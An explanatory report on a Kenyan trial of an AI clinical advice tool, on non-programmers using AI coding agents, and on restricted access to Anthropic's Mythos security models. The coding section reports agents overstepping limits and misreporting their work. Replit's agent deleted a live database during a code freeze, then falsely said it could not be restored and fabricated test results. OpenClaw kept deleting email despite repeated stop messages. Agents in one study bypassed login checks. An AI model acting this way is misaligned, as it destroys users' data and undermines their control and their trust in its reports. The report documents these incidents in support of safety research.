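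Patients reported no clear difference. At a follow-up call, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a gap that could be due to chance. About 60% of patients did not answer. Patients' later behaviour can also be a poor guide to the quality of their care. Those who had received an inappropriate medicine were less likely than other patients to seek help elsewhere, perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

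### The randomised trial of 2026

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients from April to July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Researchers telephoned the patients, and Kenyan family physicians who did not know which officers had the AI decided which events counted as treatment failures.

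Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77). The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the result is compatible with a substantial benefit, no benefit or a slight harm.

The raw rate was higher with AI while the adjusted odds were lower, probably because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. For example, one clinic might have sicker patients, with a failure rate of 4% without AI and 3% with it, while another has rates of 1% and 0.8%. If the AI group has 1,000 patients at the first clinic and 500 at the second, treatment fails for 34 of its 1,500 patients, or 2.3%. If the other group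 has 500 at the first and 1,000 at the second, treatment fails for 30 of its 1,500, or 2.0%. AI then looks worse overall even though it did better in both clinics. In the trial, the estimates favoured AI in 14 of the 16 clinics, though each one was very uncertain.

The trial was too small to settle the matter. Its planners calculated the sample needed to detect a halving of the failure rate, which was optimistic for a tool that only gives advice. Bilal Mateen, one of the investigators, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Another investigator, Alastair Denniston, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients recover whatever the officer does.

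The panel again preferred the notes written with AI. In 2,000 reviewed visits, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher with AI for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. But more specific measures of what officers did differed little between the groups. Patients with a fever were about as likely to get the correct antibiotic treatment in either group, and officers with AI diagnosed new cases of high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults assessed, compared with 5.5% without it. There was a similar gap between notes and actions in Kano.

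The investigators found no sign that AI Consult had harmed anyone. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group went to hospital or died, and the reviewers linked none of these events to the tool. With so few events, the trial could have missed a rare but serious harm. The model cost 4 cents per patient to run, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents.

The trial may also understate what the tool can do with coaching, because officers had no added incentive to use it. Consultations lasted a median of 11 minutes in both groups, whereas in the 2025 study officers with AI took about three minutes longer than the others and seemed to spend the extra time on alerts. Many officers in the trial's comparison group had probably also used an earlier version of the tool, and anything they learned from it would have narrowed the difference between the groups.

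### What happened to 1,000 red alerts

The family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 of them, but considered the officer's decision to follow or not follow it justified in only 284. A flow diagram published by Agweyu and colleagues shows where the low figure comes from by counting the alerts at each step, from the advice to the officer's response to the physicians' verdict.

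| Officer's response | Safe advice | Neutral advice | Unsafe advice | All alerts | Decision justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed in full | 180 | 6 | 9 | 195 | 180 (92%) |
| Followed in part | 532 | 25 | 16 | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| Did not follow | 206 | 9 | 17 | 232 | 18 (8%) |
| Total | 918 | 40 | 42 | 1,000 | 284 (28%) |

The panel considered 716 decisions unjustified. In 701 of them, the officer had done less than the AI advised, and in the other 15 the officer had followed the advice in full. The 28.4% therefore mostly measures under-reliance, which means ignoring or rejecting correct advice.

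This measure is harsh, though, because in more than two thirds of the unjustified decisions the officer had followed part of the advice. For example, an officer might get an alert to record the patient's temperature, order a blood test and drop an antibiotic. Doing two of these would deal with much of the problem, but the decision might still count as unjustified. The trial report does not explain how the panel separated justified decisions from unjustified ones. An officer may also have had a good reason that was not recorded, such as a patient refusing a test. In the 2025 survey, one officer complained that the AI advised against injections even when the notes said that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down.

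The officers had some ability to tell good alerts from bad ones. They ignored 40% of the unsafe alerts and 22% of the safe ones. But there were about 22 safe alerts for every unsafe one, so they missed 206 safe alerts while avoiding 17 unsafe ones. If all alerts mattered equally, the officers would have needed to be about 22 times as likely to reject an unsafe alert as a safe one for the benefits of rejecting alerts to match the harms. They were 1.8 times as likely. However, one dangerous prescription could outweigh many forgotten measurements.

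Over-reliance occurred in the same clinics. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024 in which officers used the original version of AI Consult, which they had to click to get advice. Officers left their notes unchanged in 62% of visits, although the AI's advice almost always agreed with local guidelines. Leaving the notes unchanged was probably harmless in many cases, since 63% of the original notes raised no safety concern. But the AI recommended something potentially harmful in 115 visits, and officers adopted the recommendation at least partly in 67 of them. The reviewers found no patient who was harmed as a result.

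Telling these officers to trust the AI more or less would only replace one problem with the other, as with general warnings to doctors. Both problems come partly from a lack of subject expertise. Time pressure also contributes. Njeri's team may see five or six patients an hour, and an officer with a full waiting room may ignore an alert they would agree with if they read it.

Some apparent under-reliance comes from faults in the software. In the first month of the 2025 study, AI Consult produced several red alerts for an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, recommending checking the child's breathing and giving oxygen. The infant died. Red alerts did not appear reliably on screen at the time, so nobody knows whether the officer saw them.

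### What each organisation had in place

Penda had spent years building ways to find such problems. It had used electronic records since 2017. An earlier, simpler system of automatic reminders, together with other quality work, had raised adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year. Since 2020, any employee has been able to report a safety concern, and the quality team reviews every report. For AI Consult, that team could look up the notes, the model's response and the final record for more than 8,000 model calls a day.

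Penda's staff and its records supplier could also change the system. In testing, they found that acknowledging one red alert could set off another, trapping the officer in a series of pop-ups. After the launch, staff sat with officers in every clinic and noticed that responses came too slowly to be useful, so engineers rewrote the code until the average response took less than three seconds. During the 2026 trial, a settings error gave some officers in the comparison group access to the AI. Somebody noticed and corrected the error quickly, so only 45 visits were recorded as affected. Telangana's welfare officials, by contrast, could not inspect or change their software.

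These internal checks mattered more because Kenya's medical device regulator had decided that AI Consult was outside its remit. The trial had ethics committees and an independent safety board, but a clinic that bought a similar tool for everyday use would have neither.

EHA Clinics had a custom records system, a laboratory, treatment rules that limit antibiotics and malaria drugs, and a physician available by video or telephone at its community clinic. In the study, a physician examined every patient, so a bad plan could not hurt anyone. But the Kano workers did not have several weeks of feedback on which recommendations they had been right to accept. That could be part of the reason they chose so poorly, although they also had less clinical training than the Kenyan officers and said that in 77% of visits they would normally have referred the patient to a physician.

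Penda's method might not have helped in Kano. Penda ranked officers by how many red alerts they left unresolved, which rewards clearing alerts whether or not the AI is right. That is reasonable when a review finds about 4% of the advice unsafe. In Kano, more than a third of the recommendations pointed away from the physician's plan, and the same pressure would have pushed workers to follow more of those recommendations. Penda's quality team had also read the alerts before encouraging officers to follow them.

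### Rural clinics and newer models

All these studies took place in private urban clinics with working electronic records, and their results may not hold in public rural clinics. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that clinics with lower standards of care might benefit more, because they have more errors to correct. This is plausible, but the Kano workers made many errors and still gained little. A rural worker who is alone with the patient has nobody to catch a harmful recommendation, and may be unable to follow a good one if the clinic has no laboratory or the nearest specialist is a day's journey away. Public clinics would need their own trial, with their usual staff and equipment.

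Better advice from newer models is easier to predict than a benefit to patients. Both of Penda's 2025 comparisons used GPT-4o, which newer models now far surpass. A better model could help substantially in Kano, where a large share of the recommendations were unhelpful. In Kenya, the panel already rated 92% of the alerts as safe, and the larger loss came from officers not fully using the advice. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five other models with Kenyan clinicians on 507 written scenarios. Such a test can measure the quality of a model's answers, but not whether an officer will act on them.

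A stronger model can be less useful if it takes longer to answer. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, because officers found it awkward to reverse a decision they had already explained to the patient.

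## People who cannot program running AI coding agents

When AI Consult's alerts came too slowly, Penda's engineers rewrote the code. Many people who build software with AI could not do that, because they cannot read their programs' code. They use a coding agent, an AI system that plans a program, writes it, installs any software it needs, then runs and revises it until it works. The user describes the program in ordinary language and judges it by trying it out. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, named this "vibe coding" in February 2025.

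The practice is already common. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, 2026) cites a claim by the chief executive of Replit, which sells such an agent, that 75% of Replit's users never write a line of code. Lovable, a competitor, reported more than 100,000 new applications a day in early 2026.

### Decisions the agent leaves to the user

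Suppose a shopkeeper asks an agent for a program to track stock. The agent can do little harm while it works on made-up data, but once it can access the shop's real records, it can change or delete them. The shopkeeper has to decide what the agent may do without asking, whether to accept each change, whether to keep a backup that the agent cannot access, and whether to give it a test copy of the data instead of the live one. Professional programmers make most of these decisions by habit, but a beginner may not know to make them.

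Some agents ask for permission before they act. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, describes a version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that required the user to approve every new action. Willison asked it to play a song, and it wrote a short script to control the computer's music player. Someone who cannot read such a script can only approve it on trust. That person's catch rate in the oversight formula is close to zero for faults visible only in the code. Claude Code also has an option to skip permission requests, and a user who approves every request is not much safer than one who turns them off.

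### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was using Replit's AI coding agent to build a web application for a database of business contacts. The application and database were also on Replit. After nine days Lemkin declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent should change nothing. He had also told it to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025). When he came back, the agent had deleted the live database. The database held records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to the newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs. Lemkin announced the deletion on X on 18 July.

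The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that it could not restore the data. LatestLY reproduces his post saying that the rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, had worked. Lemkin could see the application and the agent's messages, but neither was reliable. According to the AI Incident Database's *Replit* page, the agent had also produced fake data and fabricated test results. Its later explanation that it had "panicked" is weak evidence of the cause because a language model can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything.

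A skilled programmer would have given the agent a test copy of the database, withheld the password to the live one, and tried restoring a backup before relying on one. According to Replit's documentation, as quoted by The Stack, a rollback covers database changes. Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction in the chat, and the agent still had permission to delete everything.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, replied on 20 July that the deletion "should never be possible" and offered a refund. Fortune (2025) reports that the company began automatically separating test databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and worked on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. The separation would have prevented this loss without requiring any skill from Lemkin. But users still have to move changes into the live application, where a bad change can do damage, and the planning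 mode helps only those who know when to choose it.

### Moltbook's open database

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, attracted wide attention in January 2026. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, wrote that he "didn't write a single line of code" for it. He may well be able to read code, but the site went live without one essential setting. In *Hacking Moltbook*, Wiz, the security company that reported the problem, explains how its researchers found it within minutes while browsing the site as ordinary visitors.

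Moltbook stored its data with Supabase, a database service. The site's pages contained a key that visitors' browsers used to fetch data. Supabase designed such keys to be public, and relies on row-level security, a set of rules about which entries each visitor may read or change, to protect the data. Moltbook had no such rules, so anyone with the key could read and alter the whole database. It held 4,060 private conversations and 1.5 million access tokens, which would have let an attacker take over any agent's account. Some of the conversations contained users' keys to other companies' services, so the mistake also put accounts outside Moltbook at risk.

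Wiz reports 35,000 email addresses, while a news report carried by LexisNexis gives more than 6,000 belonging to owners of agents. These figures are probably consistent, because Wiz also found 29,631 addresses of people who had signed up for a planned product, and the two groups add up to about 35,600.

Schlicht could see that the site worked, but a database open to everyone looks the same to its owner as a protected one. A skilled operator would have tested it by requesting private data without logging in, as Wiz did, and taken any reply as a warning. Expertise also mattered for the repair. Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC on 31 January, and Moltbook protected the first tables at 23:29. An hour later, Wiz found that outsiders could still edit posts. Moltbook blocked that and then secured further tables that Wiz had found, finishing at 01:00. Without outside testers, Moltbook might have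 stopped after the first fix.

Wiz wants AI tools to turn on row-level security by default. Moltbook's pages would then have stayed empty until somebody wrote rules for who could see what. Bainbridge recommended this kind of obvious failure. But a user who sees an empty page will ask the agent to fix it, and the easiest fix is a rule that gives everyone access. A security flaw recorded in 2025 affected sites built with Lovable because their row-level rules were too weak to keep strangers out. A safe default therefore also needs a check that the agent has not undone it.

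### OpenClaw and the ignored stop messages

The third operator, Summer Yue, was an expert. She directs research at Meta's superintelligence laboratory on alignment, or how to make AI systems do what people intend. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source, general-purpose agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. Like a coding agent, it acts by running commands. After it had worked well on a test inbox for weeks, Yue connected it to her real one. She asked which messages it would archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to".

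A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation grows too long, the software replaces earlier parts with a summary, a step called compaction. Yue's real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, which she said removed her instruction, and the agent began deleting email.

In the screenshots Willison describes, Yue asked the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept going until she ran to the computer and ended the program. She posted about it on 23 February 2026. Dataconomy reports that Yue lost over 200 emails, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete them. One command in the screenshots moved messages to the trash, so Yue may have been able to recover some.

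Unlike Lemkin and Schlicht, Yue could see the fault as it happened. She understood it and had the right to intervene, but she had no working stop control on her phone, and a course in AI literacy would not have given her one.

Skill could still have helped earlier. PC Gamer called the cause a "rookie error", and a cautious operator would have let the agent read email but not delete it. Yue's weeks of testing also showed less than they seemed to, because the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction. But people should not need to know about compaction to sort their email safely. If the software around the model had blocked every deletion until Yue pressed a button, the agent could have lost her instruction without doing any harm.

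OpenClaw soon changed how it handles stop messages. Its notes for a test release numbered 24 February list new phrases that halt the agent, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" (OpenClaw, 2026). The notes do not mention Yue, but two of her three messages match phrases on the list. Her third, "Stop don't do anything", is not listed and might still fail, because the phrase generally has to be the whole message. The release also added stop words in Hindi, Arabic, French and other languages. Before that, typing "stop" in Hindi apparently worked only if the model followed the instruction. A large stop button would work in any language, and users would not have to remember a phrase while an agent was deleting their email.

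### How well non-programmers find faults

These incidents drew attention because they were dramatic, and they cannot show how often beginners miss faults that programmers would catch. Direct comparisons are rare. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a literature review, used 144 sources for this question but reported no finding on differences between novices and experts, because it had recorded which audience each source addressed and not how the groups compared.

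Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested ten marketing and sales professionals without programming experience. The participants read plain-language explanations of data analyses that an AI had coded. Every task came with a warning that the AI often made mistakes, and the three best performers earned a bonus. Even so, participants did not consistently catch any flaw, and all ten missed some that could have led to bad decisions. In one task, the AI was supposed to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but had tried only $1,000, and five of the ten noticed. When Virk and Liu divided the explanation into clear steps, eight of nine new participants noticed, so better presentation can make up for some missing skill when the fault is simple. The study had no programmers for comparison, and its AI model is now old.

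*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 54 non-programmers, 54 novices and 54 professionals. All three groups were about equally aware that AI-written code can look right and hide problems, but they responded differently. About 45% of professionals said they always checked code before using it, and the only respondents who said they never checked were non-programmers. Non-programmers were also more likely to give up on a fault because they could not understand the code, or to ask the AI to try again instead of looking for the cause. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) mentions a user who pasted 31 error messages in a row into an agent.

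These answers are self-reported, and people may check less than they claim. Fawzy and colleagues also found that the group labels no longer predicted behaviour once they accounted for how much each person used AI tools and how much each coded without them. People who coded more without AI checked more often, and professionals could lose the habit of checking if they hand all their coding to agents.

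Knowledge of computing seems to help even when the code is hidden. Thorgeirsson and colleagues had 100 students build small web applications through an agent without seeing any code. The students' results correlated with their scores on a computer science test (0.39) and with their writing skill (0.29). These are modest effects: by itself, the test score accounts for about 15% of the variation in results, and writing skill for about 8%. The tasks covered only what an application visibly does, so we can't tell from them whether these students would have noticed an open database.

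Ordinary programming skill may not be enough to produce secure code with an AI assistant. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers worked on security tasks with and without an AI assistant. None produced a fully secure solution either way, although they knew the researchers would assess security. Such tasks require security expertise, which many professional programmers also lack.

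### Flaws in published applications

For *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) collected 9,041 open-source applications in which AI had made at least 90% of the changes, then audited 200 that were live on the web. They confirmed 1,186 security flaws and rated about two thirds of them high or critical. Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one flaw. The study has no matching sample of human-written applications, so it does not show that AI made the applications less secure. The sample also probably includes some applications owned by programmers.

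In more than half of the flaws (658), the agent left out a security rule that the user had not asked for, such as checking on the server whether a visitor may see a record. Another 100 arose when an agent fixed a visible error by weakening a protection. In one case, the agent got around a login error by adding a login that accepted a fixed password. A beginner who keeps pasting in error messages makes this kind of repair more likely.

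In 72 cases the agent left a security step to the user without making sure the user knew about it. One agent followed good practice by exporting backups of a database, but it assumed the owner would keep them out of the published code. The owner uploaded everything to a public website, including users' email addresses and scrambled passwords.

Other faults make an application work incorrectly even when nobody attacks it. *FlowCheck* (Vir, Chilton and colleagues, 2026) describes a shopping application that displays "Discount applied!" while the total stays the same, and photo galleries that restore the wrong favourites after the page reloads. The user sees a reassuring message or a normal-looking page and has no reason to investigate.

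### Instructions and defaults that reduce flaws

Deng and colleagues also tested what might prevent the flaws. For 70 of them, they returned the project to its state before the flaw appeared and asked an agent to build the same feature again, without mentioning the flaw. They did this three times under each of eight set-ups.

| Set-up | Runs in which the flaw came back |
|---|---|
| Short request, standard agent | 54 of 210 (25.7%) |
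| Short request plus "ready for production" | 23 of 210 (11.0%) |
| Agent with added security guidance | 25 of 210 (11.9%) |
| Short request plus a call for well-structured code | 48 of 210 (22.9%) |
| Short request plus "review your changes" | 50 of 210 (23.8%) |
| Stronger model | 55 of 210 (26.2%) |
| Weaker model | 83 of 210 (39.5%) |
| Detailed technical request | 96 of 210 (45.7%) |

Adding three words, which anyone can type, more than halved the rate. The stronger model did no better than the standard one. Adding security guidance to the agent did almost as well as the three words, and a vendor could do that for all its users. That would protect first-time users in Kano as well as those in California, without requiring them to take a course.

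The most expert-sounding requests produced the least secure programs. Deng and colleagues found that the agent followed detailed technical instructions more literally and used less of its own judgment about security. A beginner who copies technical language from the internet may get a less secure program than one who asks plainly. The researchers wrote the requests themselves, so this does not mean that real programmers do worse than beginners.

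In 90 of the 434 runs where a flaw returned, the agent recognised the risk but went ahead anyway, often leaving a warning or a comment in the code. A comment does not help a user who never opens the code. Deng and colleagues recommend that agents refuse to finish until they have dealt with such a risk.

Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, tested a longer instruction, a fixed paragraph of security requirements, on 400 applications. Two agents built each of 100 designs with and without it. With the paragraph, scanning tools reported about a third fewer problems, but the applications listed roughly twice as many outside software packages as requirements. High-severity findings in the agents' own code fell by nearly half, while warnings about known flaws in the packages rose. Andročec did not confirm which findings were real. A user who pastes in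 the paragraph probably gets a safer program at first, but also more packages to keep updated for years, and a non-programmer may not know that they need updating.

### Agents as inspectors

AI can also do much of the checking that beginners cannot. It now finds large numbers of flaws in widely used software, and it can check small applications too. In an audit by Deng and colleagues, four AI reviews of each application produced 2,125 distinct suspected flaws. Another agent tried to work out how an attacker could exploit each one and kept 1,287. Human experts then confirmed 1,186 of these, or 92%. Even without the experts, a user would have received a list with relatively few false alarms.

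The AI reviews also seem to have missed little. Two security researchers independently examined 20 of the applications and found nothing that the AI had overlooked, though by the rule of three, experts might still find something extra in up to 15% of applications. The AI reviews also found 95.7% of the known flaws in a practice application. The audit took about 39 minutes of computing time per application and did work that none of Virk and Liu's marketing professionals could have done themselves. Its models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, are no longer the strongest available.

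Some vendors have built such checks into their products. Lovable, for example, offers a security scan that can fix the problems it finds, according to *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025). A scan that runs automatically before an app is published would protect more beginners than one they have to remember to start. The evidence is weaker for automatic repair than for detection, because Deng and colleagues did not test whether agents could fix the flaws without creating new ones.

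AI inspectors are less thorough at finding faults where an application fails to do what it is supposed to do. Vir and colleagues planted 30 such faults in four applications, and the best of three AI models found 26. Their own tool, which checks code against fixed rules, found all 30 with no false alarms. Someone must first state the rules, such as that a discount code must change the total, but a shopkeeper can do that without programming. However, the rules could fully express only 11 of the 23 faults the researchers had seen in an earlier trial of coding agents.

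An automatic audit of the finished program would probably have caught Moltbook's missing setting before launch. It would not have prevented the loss of Lemkin's database or Yue's email, because in both cases an agent had permission to delete live data and the only safeguard was a written instruction.

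## Restricted access to the strongest cybersecurity models

Deng and colleagues audited their 200 applications with AI models that anyone could buy. In April 2026 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, decided not to sell a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. The model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Because criminals could use the same skill to break into computers, Anthropic gave the model only to selected defenders, in a programme it described in *Project Glasswing* (2026).

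### Who got the model and who asked for it

The programme began with 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

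Banks and regulators elsewhere soon wanted the model too. The Next Web reports that in late April the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, called on the European Union to demand access, arguing that European banks could not otherwise test their systems against an attacker who had Mythos. The Bundesbank's president, Joachim Nagel, said that all institutions should be able to use the model, according to Retail Banker International. India's central bank was discussing the matter with foreign regulators. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, asked Anthropic to brief the Financial Stability Board. Most lower-income countries have no seat on the board, which brings together finance officials from the G20 economies.

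*Anthropic to offer Mythos AI access to European banks soon* (Reuters, in Cyprus Mail, 2026) suggested in April that European banks might have Anthropic's Mythos model within days or weeks. In mid-July, big British banks still had no date for access, according to Seers in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*. The few banks in Britain with access were mainly the local arms of American lenders. Even a rich country with good connections could not get the model for its banks, although the British government's AI Security Institute had been testing it since April.

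In June Anthropic announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries. The Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries* names 14 of the countries. India is the only lower-middle-income country among them, and none is in Africa or Latin America. Anthropic did not publish a full list, so it may have partners in other lower-income countries.

The way Anthropic chose partners worked against small countries. Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners with that reach is a sensible way to protect many people with few licences, but a power company that served every home in Kenya would not reach 100 million people. Kenya still benefits indirectly. Swift, whose payment messaging system is used by banks all over the world, joined in June,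 and many of the other new partners maintain software that foreign governments rely on.

Access has widened since. In August Anthropic let its business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5, the next version, and in October it opened a scheme in which security teams can apply for one of three levels of access. The price has fallen from $25 to $8 per million input tokens (fragments of text), according to Anthropic's page for the current version, *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Money is therefore less of an obstacle than it was in April, but an applicant still needs a security team. StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* describes help for public bodies that are short of funds. Many health ministries in lower-income countries would need such help, but the programme is for state, local, tribal and territorial governments in the United States.

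### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

Finding a flaw does not by itself protect anyone. Someone has to confirm that the flaw is real and report it to the software's maintainers, who write and release a fix. Every organisation that runs the software then has to install the fix. The maintainers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, are often volunteers.

Anthropic published counts for most of these steps on 22 May, in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The table covers the flaws rated high or critical, the two most serious grades.

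| Step | Who does it | Number by 22 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model reports a serious flaw | Anthropic | 6,202 |
| Expert checks the report | Mostly outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Expert confirms a real flaw | Mostly outside security firms | 1,587 |
| Expert confirms that it is serious | Mostly outside security firms | 1,094 |
| Maintainers receive a report | Anthropic | 530 |
| Maintainers release a fix | Maintainers | 75 |
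| Users install the fix | Every operator | No count |

The 530 reports include some that no expert had checked, because certain maintainers preferred to get them directly. Other maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-written bug reports and needed more time to write fixes.

A delay at any step leaves operators exposed, but the time taken to install the fix varies most between them. Anthropic says that a serious flaw found by Mythos takes two weeks to fix on average, a figure that presumably leaves out flaws still waiting for a fix. If checking and reporting take another two weeks, the fix comes out on day 28. By convention, the finder publishes the details about 45 days later, on day 73. A hospital with its own computer staff installs the fix within a week, by day 35. A clinic that updates its machines every three months may not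 install it until day 118, so it could still have the flaw for up to 45 days after the details are public. The danger can start before publication, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the fix changed.

The convention is to publish a flaw after 90 days even if the maintainers have not produced a fix. Without a fix, an operator can still switch off the affected feature or disconnect the machine, but only if someone on staff knows that the flaw exists and which machines have it.

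The backlog of unfixed flaws has since grown. By late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities to maintainers, who had fixed 97 (6%), according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026). In November, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) described a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 others reported to maintainers. If the two counts are comparable, the number of reported flaws more than tripled in six months and the share fixed fell to about 4%.

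In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the well-known security expert Schneier (2026) found it strange that almost none of the flaws had a fix and objected that Anthropic would not release the details. In May, Anthropic had given three reasons for the small number of fixes: most reports were less than 90 days old, it was probably missing some fixes, and maintainers were overloaded. The first reason has weakened with time, although many of the 4,866 reports may be recent.

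Organisations that fix their own code have done much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model on general sale. Having programmers who knew the code and could change it the same day seems to have mattered more to these companies than having the strongest model.

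Most operators cannot fix everything, so they also have to decide what to fix first. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded that year by mid-November, and that attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, which would be about 1,400 of the 2026 total. An operator that knows which flaws attackers are using, and which of them affect its own machines, has a manageable list, but otherwise it has to install every update or guess. For a clinic without computer staff, software that updates itself is probably more useful than access to Mythos.

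Automatic updates do not help with software that nobody else uses. For example, a records system that a local company wrote for a ministry is not part of the open-source projects that Anthropic scanned or the partners' own code. Its flaws stay undiscovered until someone with a good tool looks for them, and the first person to look may be a criminal.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026, organisations that did have access suddenly lost it. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to a small group and Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 had the abilities of a Mythos model, but its safeguards blocked risky cybersecurity work. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at such short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

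The government had heard of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) replied that the method had found only a few minor flaws, all already known, and that other public models could find them too. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

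Foreign customers had little reason to expect this. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software from abroad was not an export. The department had also never required a licence for an AI model itself. One customer with employees in Canada went to court, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

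American organisations got the stronger model, Mythos 5, back first. On 26 June the department exempted certain "trusted partners", and Anthropic restored the model to a group of US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic said in mid-July that it had begun giving Mythos 5 to organisations outside the United States. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to DW.

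A hospital in Lahore that used Fable 5 could not have prevented the interruption by training its staff better, because a foreign government made the decision. It could have prepared to switch to one of Anthropic's older models, which kept working, but it would have needed to check that the older model did the job well enough, as a tuberculosis programme should after a software update. While Fable 5 was still off, Vota (2026) argued in *Borrow the Ceiling While Building Africa's Artificial Intelligence Floor* that African countries should put downloaded and locally adapted models on workers' phones, where a directive from Washington cannot turn them off.

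### What the restriction achieves

The case for restricting Mythos is that attackers need only one unfixed flaw, while defenders have to fix them all. If everyone had received the model in April, criminals could have started using it that day, weeks or months before the fixes arrived. Anthropic also said in May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model. Early access lets the makers of the most widely used software fix it first, which also protects users outside Glasswing.

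The head start is short, though. *Five Eyes alliance warns frontier AI cyber threats are 'months' away* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in June the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that models capable of serious cyber harm were months from public release. Anyone can download open-weight models, and criminals can remove their safeguards. In October these models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, according to *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, 2026). If that lag holds for Mythos Preview, criminals could have a similar model to download by about November. It may take longer, because Mythos Preview was ahead of the models then on general sale.

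Six months is long enough for the hospital and the quarterly clinic in the example above to install the fix. An office that updates its machines once a year might install it as late as day 393, roughly half a year after attackers had caught up. The restriction therefore helps well-staffed operators much more than badly staffed ones. It also does little about the thousands of open-source flaws that still have no fix.

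Critics of the restriction argue that exclusion creates its own risks. Nagel wanted wide access partly to reduce misuse, and Bailey said that "no country can seal itself off" when systems cross borders. A bank in a country without access may process payments for banks that have it. An attacker who breaks into that bank can use its trusted connection to reach the others.

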